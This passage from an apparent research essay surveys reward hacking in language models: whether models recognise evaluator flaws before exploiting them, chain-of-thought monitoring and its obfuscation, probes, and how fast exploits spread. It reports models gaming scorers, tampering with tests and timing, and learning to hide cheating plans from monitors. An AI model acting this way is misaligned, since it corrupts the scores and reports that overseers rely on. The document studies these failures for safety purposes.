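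Researchers can test whether a model recognises a flaw before it learns to use it, but most studies examine a model only after its training has finished. Those studies can show whether a model that cheats recognises that it is cheating, but not whether the recognition or the cheating came first.

### Models that know they are cheating

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems on long technical tasks, describes some of the clearest examples in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one task, it asked OpenAI's model o3 to write a very fast program for a graphics chip, and a scoring program compared the result with a correct answer. o3's program found the answer that the scorer had already calculated and returned it. It also interfered with the timing to make it seem to finish almost instantly. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan followed the user's intention,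 and o3 answered "no" every time.

METR contrasts this with the CoastRunners boat, whose policy had too little general knowledge to know that it was cheating.

o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks, but cheating was more than 43 times as common on another set, where o3 could read the entire scoring function. METR suggests that seeing the function made it easier to bypass and may have prompted o3 to consider doing so, though the difficulty of the tasks could also explain the difference. If reading the code was the cause, o3 examined how its work would be scored before it tried to cheat.

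o3 also wrote about cheating in its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning that many recent models produce before their answers. METR built a classifier to detect reasoning about reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on chains of thought from METR's past queries. METR read the examples that the classifier flagged and found that they discussed the cheating in much the same way as o3's final output. An overseer who read them in time could have stopped those attempts, as the inspector with the notebook could stop the forger.

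Telling o3 not to cheat made little difference. METR tested several additions to the prompt, with 20 runs each. When the prompt described the task as helping scientists do research with real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a replication on the forum LessWrong, also found that o3 often cheated despite instructions not to. In *INFERENCEBENCH* (2026), agents had to make a language model run faster, and the prompt listed prohibited behaviours. A judge still flagged 11 of 180 runs for breaking the rules.

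Even a written plan to cheat doesn't prove that a model has found a flaw. In another of METR's tasks, o3 often assumed it had access to the answers to some programming problems and wrote code to read them, but there were no answers. METR counted these attempts as reward hacking because training might have instilled the behaviour. If so, o3 was following a habit that had earned reward elsewhere, and its plan is very little evidence about the evaluator it was facing.

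### Knowing what works and knowing what is wrong

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recognition across many more runs. They gave seven AI agents tables of data and asked them to predict one column as accurately as possible. Each table contained a shortcut that raised the score on a public test but not on a hidden one.

In one task, the rows came from entities such as users or devices, and the same entities appeared in the training data and the public test. The number to predict was

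y = βᵀx + bₑ + noise

Here βᵀx is the part that an agent can predict from the measurements x, and bₑ is an offset specific to entity e and unrelated to the measurements. An agent could average the earlier values for the same device, which captures the offset as well. The hidden test contained only new devices, so averaging did not work there.

Two language models judged the runs and classified 57.1 percent of them as reward hacking on average. In the runs that both flagged, another judge looked for signs that the agent was aware of what it was doing. It found signs in every flagged run by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and in 88.4 percent of those by DeepSeek V4 Pro. Kimi K2.5 was the exception, with no sign of awareness in 47.1 percent of its 34 runs.

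These figures probably overstate how often the agents recognised the flaw. DeepSeek's agent described the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 percent of its reward-hacking runs, but explicitly questioned whether it was valid in only 1.1 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 43.2 and 34.7 percent. An agent that writes "averaging by device reduces the error" has noticed what raises the score, but may not have noticed that the score is misleading. Human researchers make the same mistake in good faith, and Prasad and colleagues cite work that found it is one of the most common errors of its kind in published science.

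Some of the agents' awareness may also have come from the prompt. In half of the runs, it warned them against using overlapping entities, duplicated rows and similar shortcuts. An agent that mentioned the problem in those runs could have been repeating the warning. The warning reduced reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points on average, and most of that reduction came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24.4 points.

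*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) describes reward hacking as typically a blind process, in which the model doesn't know that it is departing from what people expect. The paper contrasts this with agents that knowingly break a rule when they can't finish a task otherwise. This description of reward hacking fits the CoastRunners boat and perhaps most of DeepSeek's runs, but not o3's answers to METR.

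### Asking the model afterwards

METR questioned o3 after it had produced its plan, so the answers don't show what o3 represented while planning. It may have realised that something was wrong with the plan only when asked. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its reward hacking did follow the user's intention.

Interviews with newer models aren't much more reliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute asked models about their attempts to cheat, they didn't consistently acknowledge them, and they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. Even when they acknowledged the action, they often described it as allowed, which the institute thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos Preview each called their behaviour acceptable in some answers and unacceptable in others.

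A model that calls its cheating acceptable may not have recognised the flaw, or it may have learned that such answers are well received, and the interview can't show which. Asking about the flaw before training and at regular intervals during it would be more informative, because changes in the answers could then be compared with changes in behaviour.

### Penalising the confession

The chain of thought has an advantage over an interview because the model writes it before acting. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used it to watch a model during training. The model often wrote that it intended to get around the tests for its programming tasks, and a second model caught many of these attempts by reading that reasoning.

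The researchers then penalised such reasoning by including the second model's verdict in the score. With enough training, the first model stopped writing down plans to cheat but continued to cheat.

Selection alone could make a model stop mentioning a flaw it exploits, even if the model never learned to conceal what it knew. Suppose a monitor takes two points off any answer whose reasoning mentions that the citation grader never looks sources up. An honest answer scores six, an answer with an invented source scores five if it includes the remark, and one without the remark scores seven. If nine out of ten answers with invented sources include the remark at first, and training follows the reweighting formula with η = 1, each round multiplies the ratio of those without the remark to those with it by exp(2), or about 7.4. After two rounds, 86 percent of the answers with invented sources omit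 the remark.

The monitor has become part of the evaluator, and its flaw is that it misses invented sources when the policy doesn't write the remark about the grader's mistake. Training exploits this flaw in the same way as it exploits the grader's, and this requires no intent to hide anything. After training, an overseer who reads only the text can't tell whether the policy still represents the grader's mistake or just has a habit of inventing sources.

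The experiment also raises doubts about the confessions the model wrote before the penalty. Policy-gradient training reinforces whole answers, so the confessions could have become common just because they appeared alongside the exploit. The cheating continued after they disappeared, so the model evidently no longer needed to write them in order to cheat, though it may have needed them when it first tried.

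For this reason, METR warns against training a model to avoid a monitor, and would prefer developers to use the monitor's findings to fix the scoring function. Developers can create the same pressure by accident if part of the score depends on the chain of thought.

### Shortcuts that go unmentioned

A model can leave a shortcut out of its reasoning even if nobody penalises it for mentioning the shortcut. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained models on questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded them for giving that answer. The models learned to use the hints almost all the time but rarely mentioned them.

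Following a hint is so easy that a model doesn't need to write anything about it, just as people can add two and two without writing out the steps and still know what they are doing. A model's failure to mention the hint therefore doesn't prove that it exploited a flaw it hadn't recognised.

Harder shortcuts leave more evidence in a model's reasoning. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* describes an experiment with clues of varying difficulty. When a model needed its chain of thought to use a clue, the reasoning almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use. So if a model carries out a complicated exploit and its reasoning contains no trace of it, the model probably didn't work the exploit out on that occasion. The lack of a trace is much weaker evidence when the exploit is simple, such as ending an answer with a made-up monograph.

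Training can reduce the reasoning a model needs to use an exploit. A model might need a page of reasoning to discover that a grader accepts a certain phrase, but once training has made the phrase common in its answers, the model can write it without any reasoning.

### Learning to convince people

In an earlier paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training can make a model better at misleading people without anyone intending it. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train the language model to score well with the reward model.

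Wen and colleagues used two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. They trained the question-answering model in two ways, once using ratings of similar arguments and once using general ratings of chatbots. They didn't have enough ratings of programs, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests of each program. This imitated the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests before deciding.

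They then asked people to judge answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each question and ten for each program:

| Source of the training score | Rise in approval | People's error rate before | People's error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| General chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% | 45.7% |

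People approved more answers, although the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. When the training used ratings of similar arguments, people accepted 65.1 percent of wrong answers, up from 41.0 percent. The question-answering model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors people look for.

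A person who did these things would almost certainly be doing them on purpose. But the programming model's training score came from two automatic tests, so no person ever rewarded it for a convincing program. Its programs could become more misleading to people just because the tests and the people missed similar errors. This is fairly good evidence that training can exploit weaknesses in human judgment without the model thinking about the humans.

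Wen and colleagues also looked for deception inside the models using a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. In earlier work, researchers had deliberately trained a different model to write flawed programs in response to a trigger, and the same kind of probe was nearly perfect at detecting when that model was doing so. On the RLHF models, the probe performed no better than chance.

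We would expect this if the models did not intend to mislead. But the probe could also have failed because it had learned to recognise a different kind of deception. Wen and colleagues conclude only that a method's success at detecting intended deception is a poor test of whether it can detect unintended deception.

### Blind selection among a model's proposals

In some systems, a language model proposes changes and an outer loop keeps whichever ones score best. The model might recognise a flaw even though the loop can't.

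A system of this kind produced the prompt that Wahi describes, which won a judge's approval by adopting the judge's vocabulary. A change to a shared prompt has a larger effect than a misleading explanation, because the system applies the prompt to every later input, while the explanation affects only one answer. In a separate incident that Wahi reports, corrupted labels led an optimization process to remove correct compliance rules. A language model could probably have explained why the rules mattered, but its explanation would have made no difference unless the score took it into account.

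Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer (2025) used language models to write programs for graphics chips, and an evolutionary search to keep those that ran fast and passed a correctness check. The company announced large speedups, but outside programmers soon found that some programs weren't doing the required work. Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a flaw in the evaluation code. A language model might have written such a program deliberately or by mistake. The search would have kept it either way, because it measured only speed and apparent correctness.

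The case for recognition is stronger with the Darwin Gödel Machine (2025), a coding agent that rewrites its own code. In one experiment, its developers tried to stop it from falsely claiming to have used software tools. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the scoring program needed to detect false claims, despite instructions to leave them alone. The language model had access to a description of the problem, so it could well have understood what the markers were for.

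Systems like these at least leave written proposals for an overseer to read. But if a model proposes a hundred changes for sensible reasons and one happens to trigger a flaw, the loop will select that one, and the record will contain only sensible reasons. Dai's overseer, with his faulty attack detector, was in the same situation.

### Following a model through training

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, come closest to testing the ordering claim directly. They used reinforcement learning to train a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems. The model's score was the proportion of tests its programs passed, but the test program was incomplete and had three weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. The model was given the problem but no information about the tests or their weaknesses. A complete set of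 tests, not used in training, measured whether the model's programs worked.

Beigi and colleagues called a program a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the incomplete tests and less than 0.1 on the complete ones. At intervals during training, they showed the model the same collection of programs, including some hacks, and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether it could pass despite failing the task. Two other language models then rated the answers from 0 to 5.

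| What the model does | Training step |
|---|---|
| Gives clear verdicts on whether programs are correct | 27 |
| Predicts what the evaluator will accept | 47 |
| Explains how a program could exploit the evaluator | 103 |
| Produces hacks in at least a quarter of its answers | 164 |

The model appeared to recognise the flaws about 60 steps before it exploited them regularly. The answers also helped to predict later hacking. Among checkpoints with hack rates below 5 percent, those with high combined ratings reached an average hack rate of 37 percent twenty steps later.

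This is the best evidence so far for the ordering claim, but it is weaker than it looks in the table. A model can rate well for correctness by giving any clear verdict with good reasons, even a wrong one, such as a confident explanation of why a hack is correct. What happened at step 27 is therefore little evidence of recognition. Explanations of an exploit, which became common around step 103, are much closer to the evidence the ordering claim needs.

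The model had also started hacking earlier. In an example from step 40, it submitted a program that fooled the tests, and its reasoning treated the program as a correct solution. At step 80 it was unsure whether the trick counted, and by step 140 it wrote that the trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests. Beigi and colleagues found the same change in the model's reasoning about a fixed set of hacks. At step 40, it defended 82 percent of them as correct and acknowledged that 11 percent were wrong. By step 200, those figures were 14 percent and 74 percent.

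The model therefore used the exploit first, then recognised it, and then used it widely, in roughly that order. Recognition came early enough that it could help an overseer who only needs to keep the exploit from becoming common. But training was already rewarding the exploit while the model still mostly called it correct, which is hard to reconcile with the rule that someone must identify a flaw before anyone can start to benefit from it. The early hacks may even have led to recognition, because a model that produces many of them has more opportunity to learn how they differ from real solutions.

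The questions also contained strong hints. One mentioned a limited evaluator "such as an incomplete test harness", and another asked for a way to pass the tests despite failing the task. The model could also see the finished hack. Beigi and colleagues report that nearly a third of the exploit recognition they found through questioning was missing from the chain of thought. The model may have used this knowledge without mentioning it, or worked it out only when asked such a leading question. The hints can't be the whole explanation, since the model did much worse on the same questions early in training. But the questions measure whether the model can explain a flaw with help, which is easier than noticing one alone.

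### Changing the evaluator

Beigi and colleagues also took the model at about step 180, when roughly 40 percent of its answers were hacks, and continued training copies of it with different evaluators. When they repaired two of the three weaknesses, the model switched to exploiting the third. It became better at explaining that weakness 12 to 17 steps before it began to exploit it more. This fits the claim that recognition comes first better than the earlier training does, perhaps because the model had already learned what an exploit looks like and could apply the idea to another weakness.

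When the researchers switched to the complete tests, hacks fell to 6 percent of answers within 20 steps, but the model remained just as good at explaining them. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed tests, and hacking became common again in 22 steps instead of 164. A model can evidently recognise a flaw for a long time without exploiting it, so a fall in cheating doesn't show an overseer that the model has forgotten how to cheat.

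When they trained other models, the ones better at explaining hacks again did not always hack more. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was best at explaining hacks in its comparison group, but it hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. A model with only 1.5 billion parameters did little of either. Other experiments count against taking this as evidence that a model has to be able to recognise a flaw before it can learn to exploit one. Lyu and colleagues, for example, could predict which flaw their small policy would exploit first without considering what it understood.

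Reinforcement learning seems to affect models' tendency to exploit flaws as well as their ability to explain them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a closely related model trained with more reinforcement learning, and found that R1-Zero hacked substantially more on identical tasks. The comparison doesn't measure recognition, so R1-Zero may have been better at finding flaws or more likely to exploit the ones it found.

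An overseer may not need to detect recognition to get an early warning. Before the main training run started, *SimHack* predicted when hacking would become common, with a median error of 11.3 percent in its programming experiments. A developer with such a forecast could prepare for the exploit before the model showed any detectable recognition of the flaw.

### Looking inside the network

Probes offer a way to look for recognition that a model doesn't put into words. Beigi and colleagues recorded the network's internal activity just before it answered their questions. They averaged the activity for questions that it answered well and for those it answered badly, and subtracted one average from the other:

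v = mean(h | high rating) − mean(h | low rating)

In this formula, h is a list of numbers describing the activity at one layer of the network, and v is the direction in which that activity shifts when the model gives a good answer. The researchers calculated v from a late stage of training and then measured how strongly earlier versions of the model showed the same shift. The signal for explaining an exploit appeared at step 96, before the explanations became common at step 103. It was also strong when the exploit was absent from the chain of thought.

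This method can test whether the exploit depends on what the probe detects, which an interview cannot do. When Beigi and colleagues removed the three directions for correctness, evaluator predictions and exploits, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points. The model's programming accuracy, measured without mentioning an evaluator, barely changed. Removing other directions as a control had less effect on hacking. So something the probes detected was helping to cause the hacks.

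The directions that were removed may not have represented recognition of the flaw. Without them, the model also wrote fewer honest but partial solutions that passed the incomplete tests, and more programs that failed altogether. It seems to have become worse at satisfying tests in general, as we would expect if the directions carried information about what tests accept. A model can use such information without representing that the tests are wrong. Beigi and colleagues interpret the result as evidence about behaviour directed at evaluators, and don't recommend removing the directions as a remedy.

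Other internal signals precede hacking but contain even less information about the flaw. People tend to cheat more when they are falling short of a goal, and *Breaking Bad* (2026) tests whether something similar happens in language models. It studies an internal state that represents a task as "going badly", using a measure built without any examples of hacking. Artificially strengthening or weakening this state showed that it helps to drive reward hacking. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that an internal representation of desperation makes hacking more likely, sometimes without any trace of emotion in the text.

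An overseer could use such a signal to decide which attempts to examine first. But a model can struggle without having found a flaw in its evaluator. If a model began inventing books whenever it struggled with a question, the overseer could predict from the signal when this would happen, but would still have to discover that the books don't exist.

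## Is there time to notice an exploit while it is spreading?

In Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the model submitted a hack by step 40, but hacks didn't make up a quarter of its answers until step 164. An overseer who missed the first hack still had more than 100 steps to find the flaw. This suggests the weaker claim that someone can identify a flaw before its exploit becomes common, even if nobody does before its first use. Hubinger relied on something similar when he expected training to be slow and continuous.

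### A slow start and a fast finish

The time available is easy to calculate for a policy with only two possible answers, an honest one and one with an invented source. The policy stores a number called a logit for each answer, and the difference between the two logits determines the odds of giving one rather than the other. Let p be the probability of the answer with the invented source and Δ the extra score it earns.

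Plain policy-gradient training moves each logit in proportion to its effect on the average score. Raising the fake's logit slightly raises the average score at a rate of Δp(1 − p), and raising the honest answer's logit lowers it at the same rate. Training therefore widens the gap between them at a rate of 2Δp(1 − p). Each small increase in the gap raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, so

dp/dt = 2Δp²(1 − p)²

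where t is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. If the fake starts with probability p₀, it reaches one half after a time

T = (1/2Δ) · [1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀)]

With Δ = 0.4 and a base rate of 0.001, this comes to about 1,266 units. Fakes stay below 1 percent for about 1,131 of those units, and later go from 10 to 50 percent in only 17.

The slow start comes from the p² in the equation. A rare fake seldom appears, so training seldom rewards it, and raising the logit of a very improbable answer hardly changes how often the policy gives it. Fakes spread over 60,000 times faster at a probability of one half than at one in a thousand. Only the first of these effects occurs under the reweighting rule, where fakes stay below 1 percent for only about a third of the time they take to reach one half.

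T is roughly proportional to 1/p₀, so an exploit that starts ten times rarer gives the overseer about ten times as long to notice it. But a developer usually wants rare, high-scoring behaviour to spread quickly, because it may be a real improvement. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) treats the slow start as a weakness of the algorithm. In its example with three actions, the highest-scoring action started at 1 percent and the second highest at 5 percent. The policy first moved towards a worse action and took more than 7,000 iterations to get away from it. When those two starting probabilities were swapped, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 iterations. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) proposes an update that gives the highest-scoring action the largest push in such situations, so it would also help an exploit to spread.

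Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a popular method, shortens the slow start. It compares several answers to the same question and divides their score differences by the standard deviation of the scores. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives an equation for GRPO with the same p²(1 − p)² term, divided by that standard deviation. In the two-answer example, the standard deviation is Δ√(p(1 − p)). This is tiny while fakes are rare, so dividing by it speeds up their spread when it would otherwise be slowest. The time fakes take to reach one half falls from 1,266 units to about 32, of which 22 are spent below 1 percent. Developers would probably use different learning rates for the two methods, so the totals aren't directly comparable, but the share of time spent below 1 percent also falls, from 89 to 69 percent. The division also cancels Δ, so if nothing else affects the score, an exploit that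 earns a tiny undeserved bonus spreads as fast as one that earns a large bonus.

### How many answers would a reviewer have to read?

If fakes make up a share p of all answers, a reviewer who reads n random answers has a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of seeing at least one. For the plain policy gradient, this gives:

| Share of fakes | Time when reached | Time left until one half | Answers to read for a 95% chance of seeing one |
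|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 1,266 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1,131 | 135 | 299 |
| 10% | 1,249 | 17 | 29 |

The overseer has the most time when fakes are hardest to find. The runs in *SimHack* averaged about 250 attempts per step, so training at that rate would produce 3,000 answers in about 12 steps. That would be a lot for one person to read, but a program could check them all.

Seeing a fake only helps if the reviewer recognises it. If he recognises one in ten, he has to read about 30,000 answers to have the same chance of catching one. If he also wrongly suspects 1 percent of honest answers, then in 3,000 answers he will have about 30 honest ones to investigate along with three fakes.

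A reviewer who shares the grader's blind spot won't recognise any of the answers that exploit it, however many he reads. He needs a different kind of check. For example, looking up 50 cited books in a catalogue would expose the problem in an afternoon, even if he suspected nothing in particular.

Training can also make recognition harder, as it did for the people who judged answers in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

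For an exploit that somebody already suspects, there may be a cheaper way to measure a low rate. In *reward hacking indicators*, EleutherAI describes a test that starts the model's chain of thought with a passage of reasoning that leads towards the exploit, then lets the model continue. The probability of the exploit by that route is

P(passage) × P(exploit | passage)

The model's probabilities give the chance that it writes the passage, and a few dozen continuations give a rough estimate of how often it then cheats. If the model would write the passage once in 10,000 attempts and then cheat half the time, the exploit's rate by that route is 1 in 20,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 60,000 attempts to detect that reliably. EleutherAI is still testing how accurate such estimates are. The method also needs someone to write the incriminating passage, so it can't reveal a flaw that nobody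 has thought of.

### The shape of real training runs

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) measured how quickly a planted exploit spreads. The company trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest, and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. It repeated the experiment with different words:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half of stories used it |
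|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Rarer words took longer, but not by as much as the plain equation predicts. "Copper" was five times rarer than "midnight" at the start and took 2.5 times as long. The equation gives a ratio of about 4.7, while simple reweighting gives about 1.4. All these starting rates are multiples of 1 in 640, so Prime Intellect probably measured them on 640 stories, only one of which contained "Tuesday". With a sample that small, a developer could easily miss the word and conclude that the model never used it.

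In other runs, the model was rewarded for using the word "silver" and also had to follow visible instructions about its writing. The word appeared in almost no answers for a while, then rose to about half of them in roughly 20 steps. Prime Intellect found that the scores for the word varied most within a step or two of that point. This peak gives no early warning, because the variance of a yes-or-no score is p(1 − p), which is greatest when half the answers contain the word.

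The exploit also took over sooner when the model had little chance of earning reward honestly. When the model had to satisfy every instruction to earn any visible reward, and almost never did, "silver" took over by step 38. When it could improve steadily on seven instructions, the takeover came at step 77. An overseer who partly suspected the exploit could also hasten it. Telling the model not to write about metals or metallic colours brought the takeover forward from step 64 to step 41, perhaps because the instruction put related words into the prompt. These are small models with an artificial exploit, and the company doesn't report repeating each condition many times.

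SimHack's programming experiments are closer to ordinary training. They cover 325 runs in which models could write their own tests or hard-code answers to the examples they were shown. The paper defines onset as the first step at which at least half of all attempts are hacks, which is late for an overseer who hopes to act while hacks are still rare. Onset also varied widely by chance. When the researchers used five complete runs to predict the median onset in other runs with identical settings, they were off by 23.5 percent on average.

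Sampling more attempts per problem or starting with easy problems could make onset earlier. The researchers used their simulator, SimHack, to choose better orders for the problems, which delayed onset by 96.6 percent on average compared with four ordinary orders. That nearly doubles the overseer's time, but SimHack learns from earlier runs in which a detector has already labelled the hacks, so it can only forecast exploits that somebody has identified. The most common bad attempts are also not always the ones to worry about. Ordinary wrong programs that happened to pass the visible examples were fairly common at first, but hard-coded answers, which were much rarer, eventually became dominant.

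In other runs, cheating doesn't rise smoothly. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) trained two small models on programming problems and found that both tried to rewrite the tests early on, went back to solving the problems, and later returned to cheating with a more effective method. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model. The first attempts would have warned an overseer, but someone who started watching after the models went back to solving the problems could have concluded that training had stopped the cheating.

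In *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI reports that Qwen models were very slow to learn any of 26 kinds of exploit unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. Without such a prompt, an overseer would have had plenty of time to notice an exploit spreading, although this may not hold for other models.

### When the score rises and quality falls

An overseer could watch for a fall in quality without searching for any particular exploit. In *Countdown-Code*, true performance stopped improving or started to fall at about the time cheating began. The researchers could see this because they had a reliable measure of true performance, which a developer with a flawed evaluator may not have.

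The best-known measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its scores "gold". It picked the better answer in each pair, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate its choices. Then they optimized a language model against each smaller reward model and scored its answers with the gold model.

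The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Write d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting policy, and U for the gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit well:

best-of-n: U(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: U(d) = d(α − β log d)

α describes the early improvement, and β describes how strongly further optimization erodes it. Both depend on the method and the reward model, and β was smaller for larger reward models. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

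With best-of-n, U peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. With reinforcement learning, it returns to zero at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. The overseer therefore has some room for error, but the early decline is hard to notice. A best-of-n policy whose d is 20 percent past the peak has lost only 4 percent of its gain, while the developer sees the best scores so far.

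The experiments use old, small models, and Gao and colleagues warn that their policies were too weak to manipulate an evaluator deliberately. The gold model also defines what is good, so the experiments can't measure its own errors. If it rewarded invented books, the gold score would rise as they spread.

A recent follow-up suggests when to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

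√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the divergence the developer allows. Beyond about log M, more divergence brings no further benefit and risks doing harm. To double the useful divergence, a developer has to square the number of comparisons. An overseer could use this rule to stop training in time without finding a single flaw. But the comparisons again come from the model that defines the truth, so the rule offers no protection against a mistake that all the raters share.

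### Surprises in larger models

Watching for exploits in a small model before training a large one can fail to give a developer early warning, as Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They tested nine flawed scores in four simulated settings (traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment and an Atari game), using networks of very different sizes. With five of the scores, true performance got worse as the networks grew. In four of those cases the change was abrupt, and the larger networks behaved quite differently from the smaller ones.

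In one traffic simulation, a neural network controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The aim was to keep journey times short, but the score measured average speed. Small networks merged their cars, which slowed the others a little. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road, so the many cars already on the motorway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but left the stopped cars stuck on the slip road. A developer who had watched only the small networks would have seen no sign of this exploit.

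The abrupt changes came with increasing model size, so they don't show how quickly an exploit spreads within a single training run. When Pan and colleagues varied training time in the Atari game, true performance first improved along with the score and then declined.

They also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing each policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy. On their measure, a perfect detector would score 100 percent and guessing would score 50. One detector scored 88.9 percent on one traffic task but only 45.2 percent in the epidemic simulation, and every detector they report scored below 60 percent on at least one task. Unusual behaviour can be a useful sign of a bad policy, but a better policy also behaves differently from the one it replaces.

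More capable models don't always hack more. *SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' results on visible tests with their results on hidden ones. Nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests. Stronger models had a smaller gap between the two, probably because they were better at building what the specification required, but the gap never disappeared. The comparison covers finished models, so it doesn't contradict Pan and colleagues' finding that a larger network can suddenly learn a new exploit during training.

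### Chains of thought graded by accident

In 2026, OpenAI found that some of the language models grading its reinforcement learning had been able to see the chains of thought of the models in training. OpenAI had not intended this, and noticed it only after building a system to detect such exposure and running it on past training. The exposure can teach a model to leave things out of its reasoning, as a deliberate penalty did in an earlier OpenAI experiment.

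OpenAI concluded that the exposure had probably done little harm. It shared a draft of its analysis with the safety organisation Redwood Research, whose *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes the evidence. First, seeing the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders. A grader that saw it agreed with one that didn't about as often as two graders without access agreed with each other when their prompts differed slightly. Second, a score for how well monitors can use a model's reasoning stayed fairly constant through the affected training. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, and that score didn't change, but it didn't retrain GPT-5.4 Thinking. Third, OpenAI ran experiments that deliberately put pressure on chains of thought. All but one involved more affected samples than any released model, and the properties OpenAI measured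 didn't change substantially.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80 percent of the extra concern the incident had caused. But it argued that an effect too small to measure in a grader could still build up in the policy over a very long training run. Suppose the model mentions a wish for power in 0.1 percent of the affected attempts, and the grader lowers the score only for those. The affected grader scored 1.5 percent of GPT-5.4 Thinking's attempts, so the penalty would reach 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives 150, apparently by mistake.) The model might still learn to stop mentioning the wish. The comparison of graders would almost certainly miss the penalty, and the monitoring score might not change either, because the rest of the model's reasoning would be the same as before.

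The review assumes that weak pressure adds up in proportion to its strength. If access to the reasoning explains one ten-thousandth of the spread in scores, then 10,000 attempts change the reasoning about as much as one attempt would at full strength. The equation for plain policy gradients is consistent with this, since a score difference one tenth as large takes ten times as long to have the same effect. Outsiders can't tell whether training was long enough for such weak pressure to matter, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret. The review suggests that even one ten-thousandth of that training might be more than most published experiments on the subject have used.

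The same equation also partly supports OpenAI. Training can penalise a remark only when the model makes it, so rare remarks disappear slowly. With a penalty of 0.4, reducing a remark's frequency from 0.1 to 0.05 percent of attempts takes about 1,250 units, almost as long as the fake citation took to rise from 0.1 to 50 percent. But real networks don't learn each remark separately. When Prime Intellect rewarded the word "Tuesday", the frequency of nine other words it was tracking changed by more than five percentage points, so a penalty on one kind of remark might well suppress others.

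Redwood Research thought there was perhaps a 3 percent chance that the training had taught the models to hide misaligned goals or other worrying thoughts. It also expected monitors to keep catching most harmful actions, because a model would probably still reason openly while carrying them out. The bigger problem would be that developers missed evidence about the model's goals.

Anthropic made a similar mistake. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, also from Redwood Research, a technical error exposed about 8 percent of chains of thought to the reward function while Anthropic was training Claude Mythos. The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

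## Do more knowledge, narrower channels and stricter approval still protect the evaluator?

An overseer can miss a problem in training for a long time, so he needs protections that work before anyone notices it. Researchers have proposed several against deliberate attackers: giving the overseer more knowledge, limiting the messages that reach him, and restricting which behaviour he approves. Any of these could also stop a selection process from exploiting a flaw, provided the protection doesn't depend on the attacker knowing about the flaw.

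### Sharing the agent's knowledge

Informed oversight doesn't protect the evaluator from a flaw that nobody has identified, because an overseer who knows only what the agent knows will miss any flaw the agent hasn't noticed. In *Debate update*, a 2020 report on experiments with AI debate, Barnes and Christiano explain that they are worried about misalignment rather than incompetence, so they want models to reveal everything the models know. They have in mind cases where the model knows what a dangerous action will do and knows that people won't like it, so an overseer with the same knowledge could see the harm coming.

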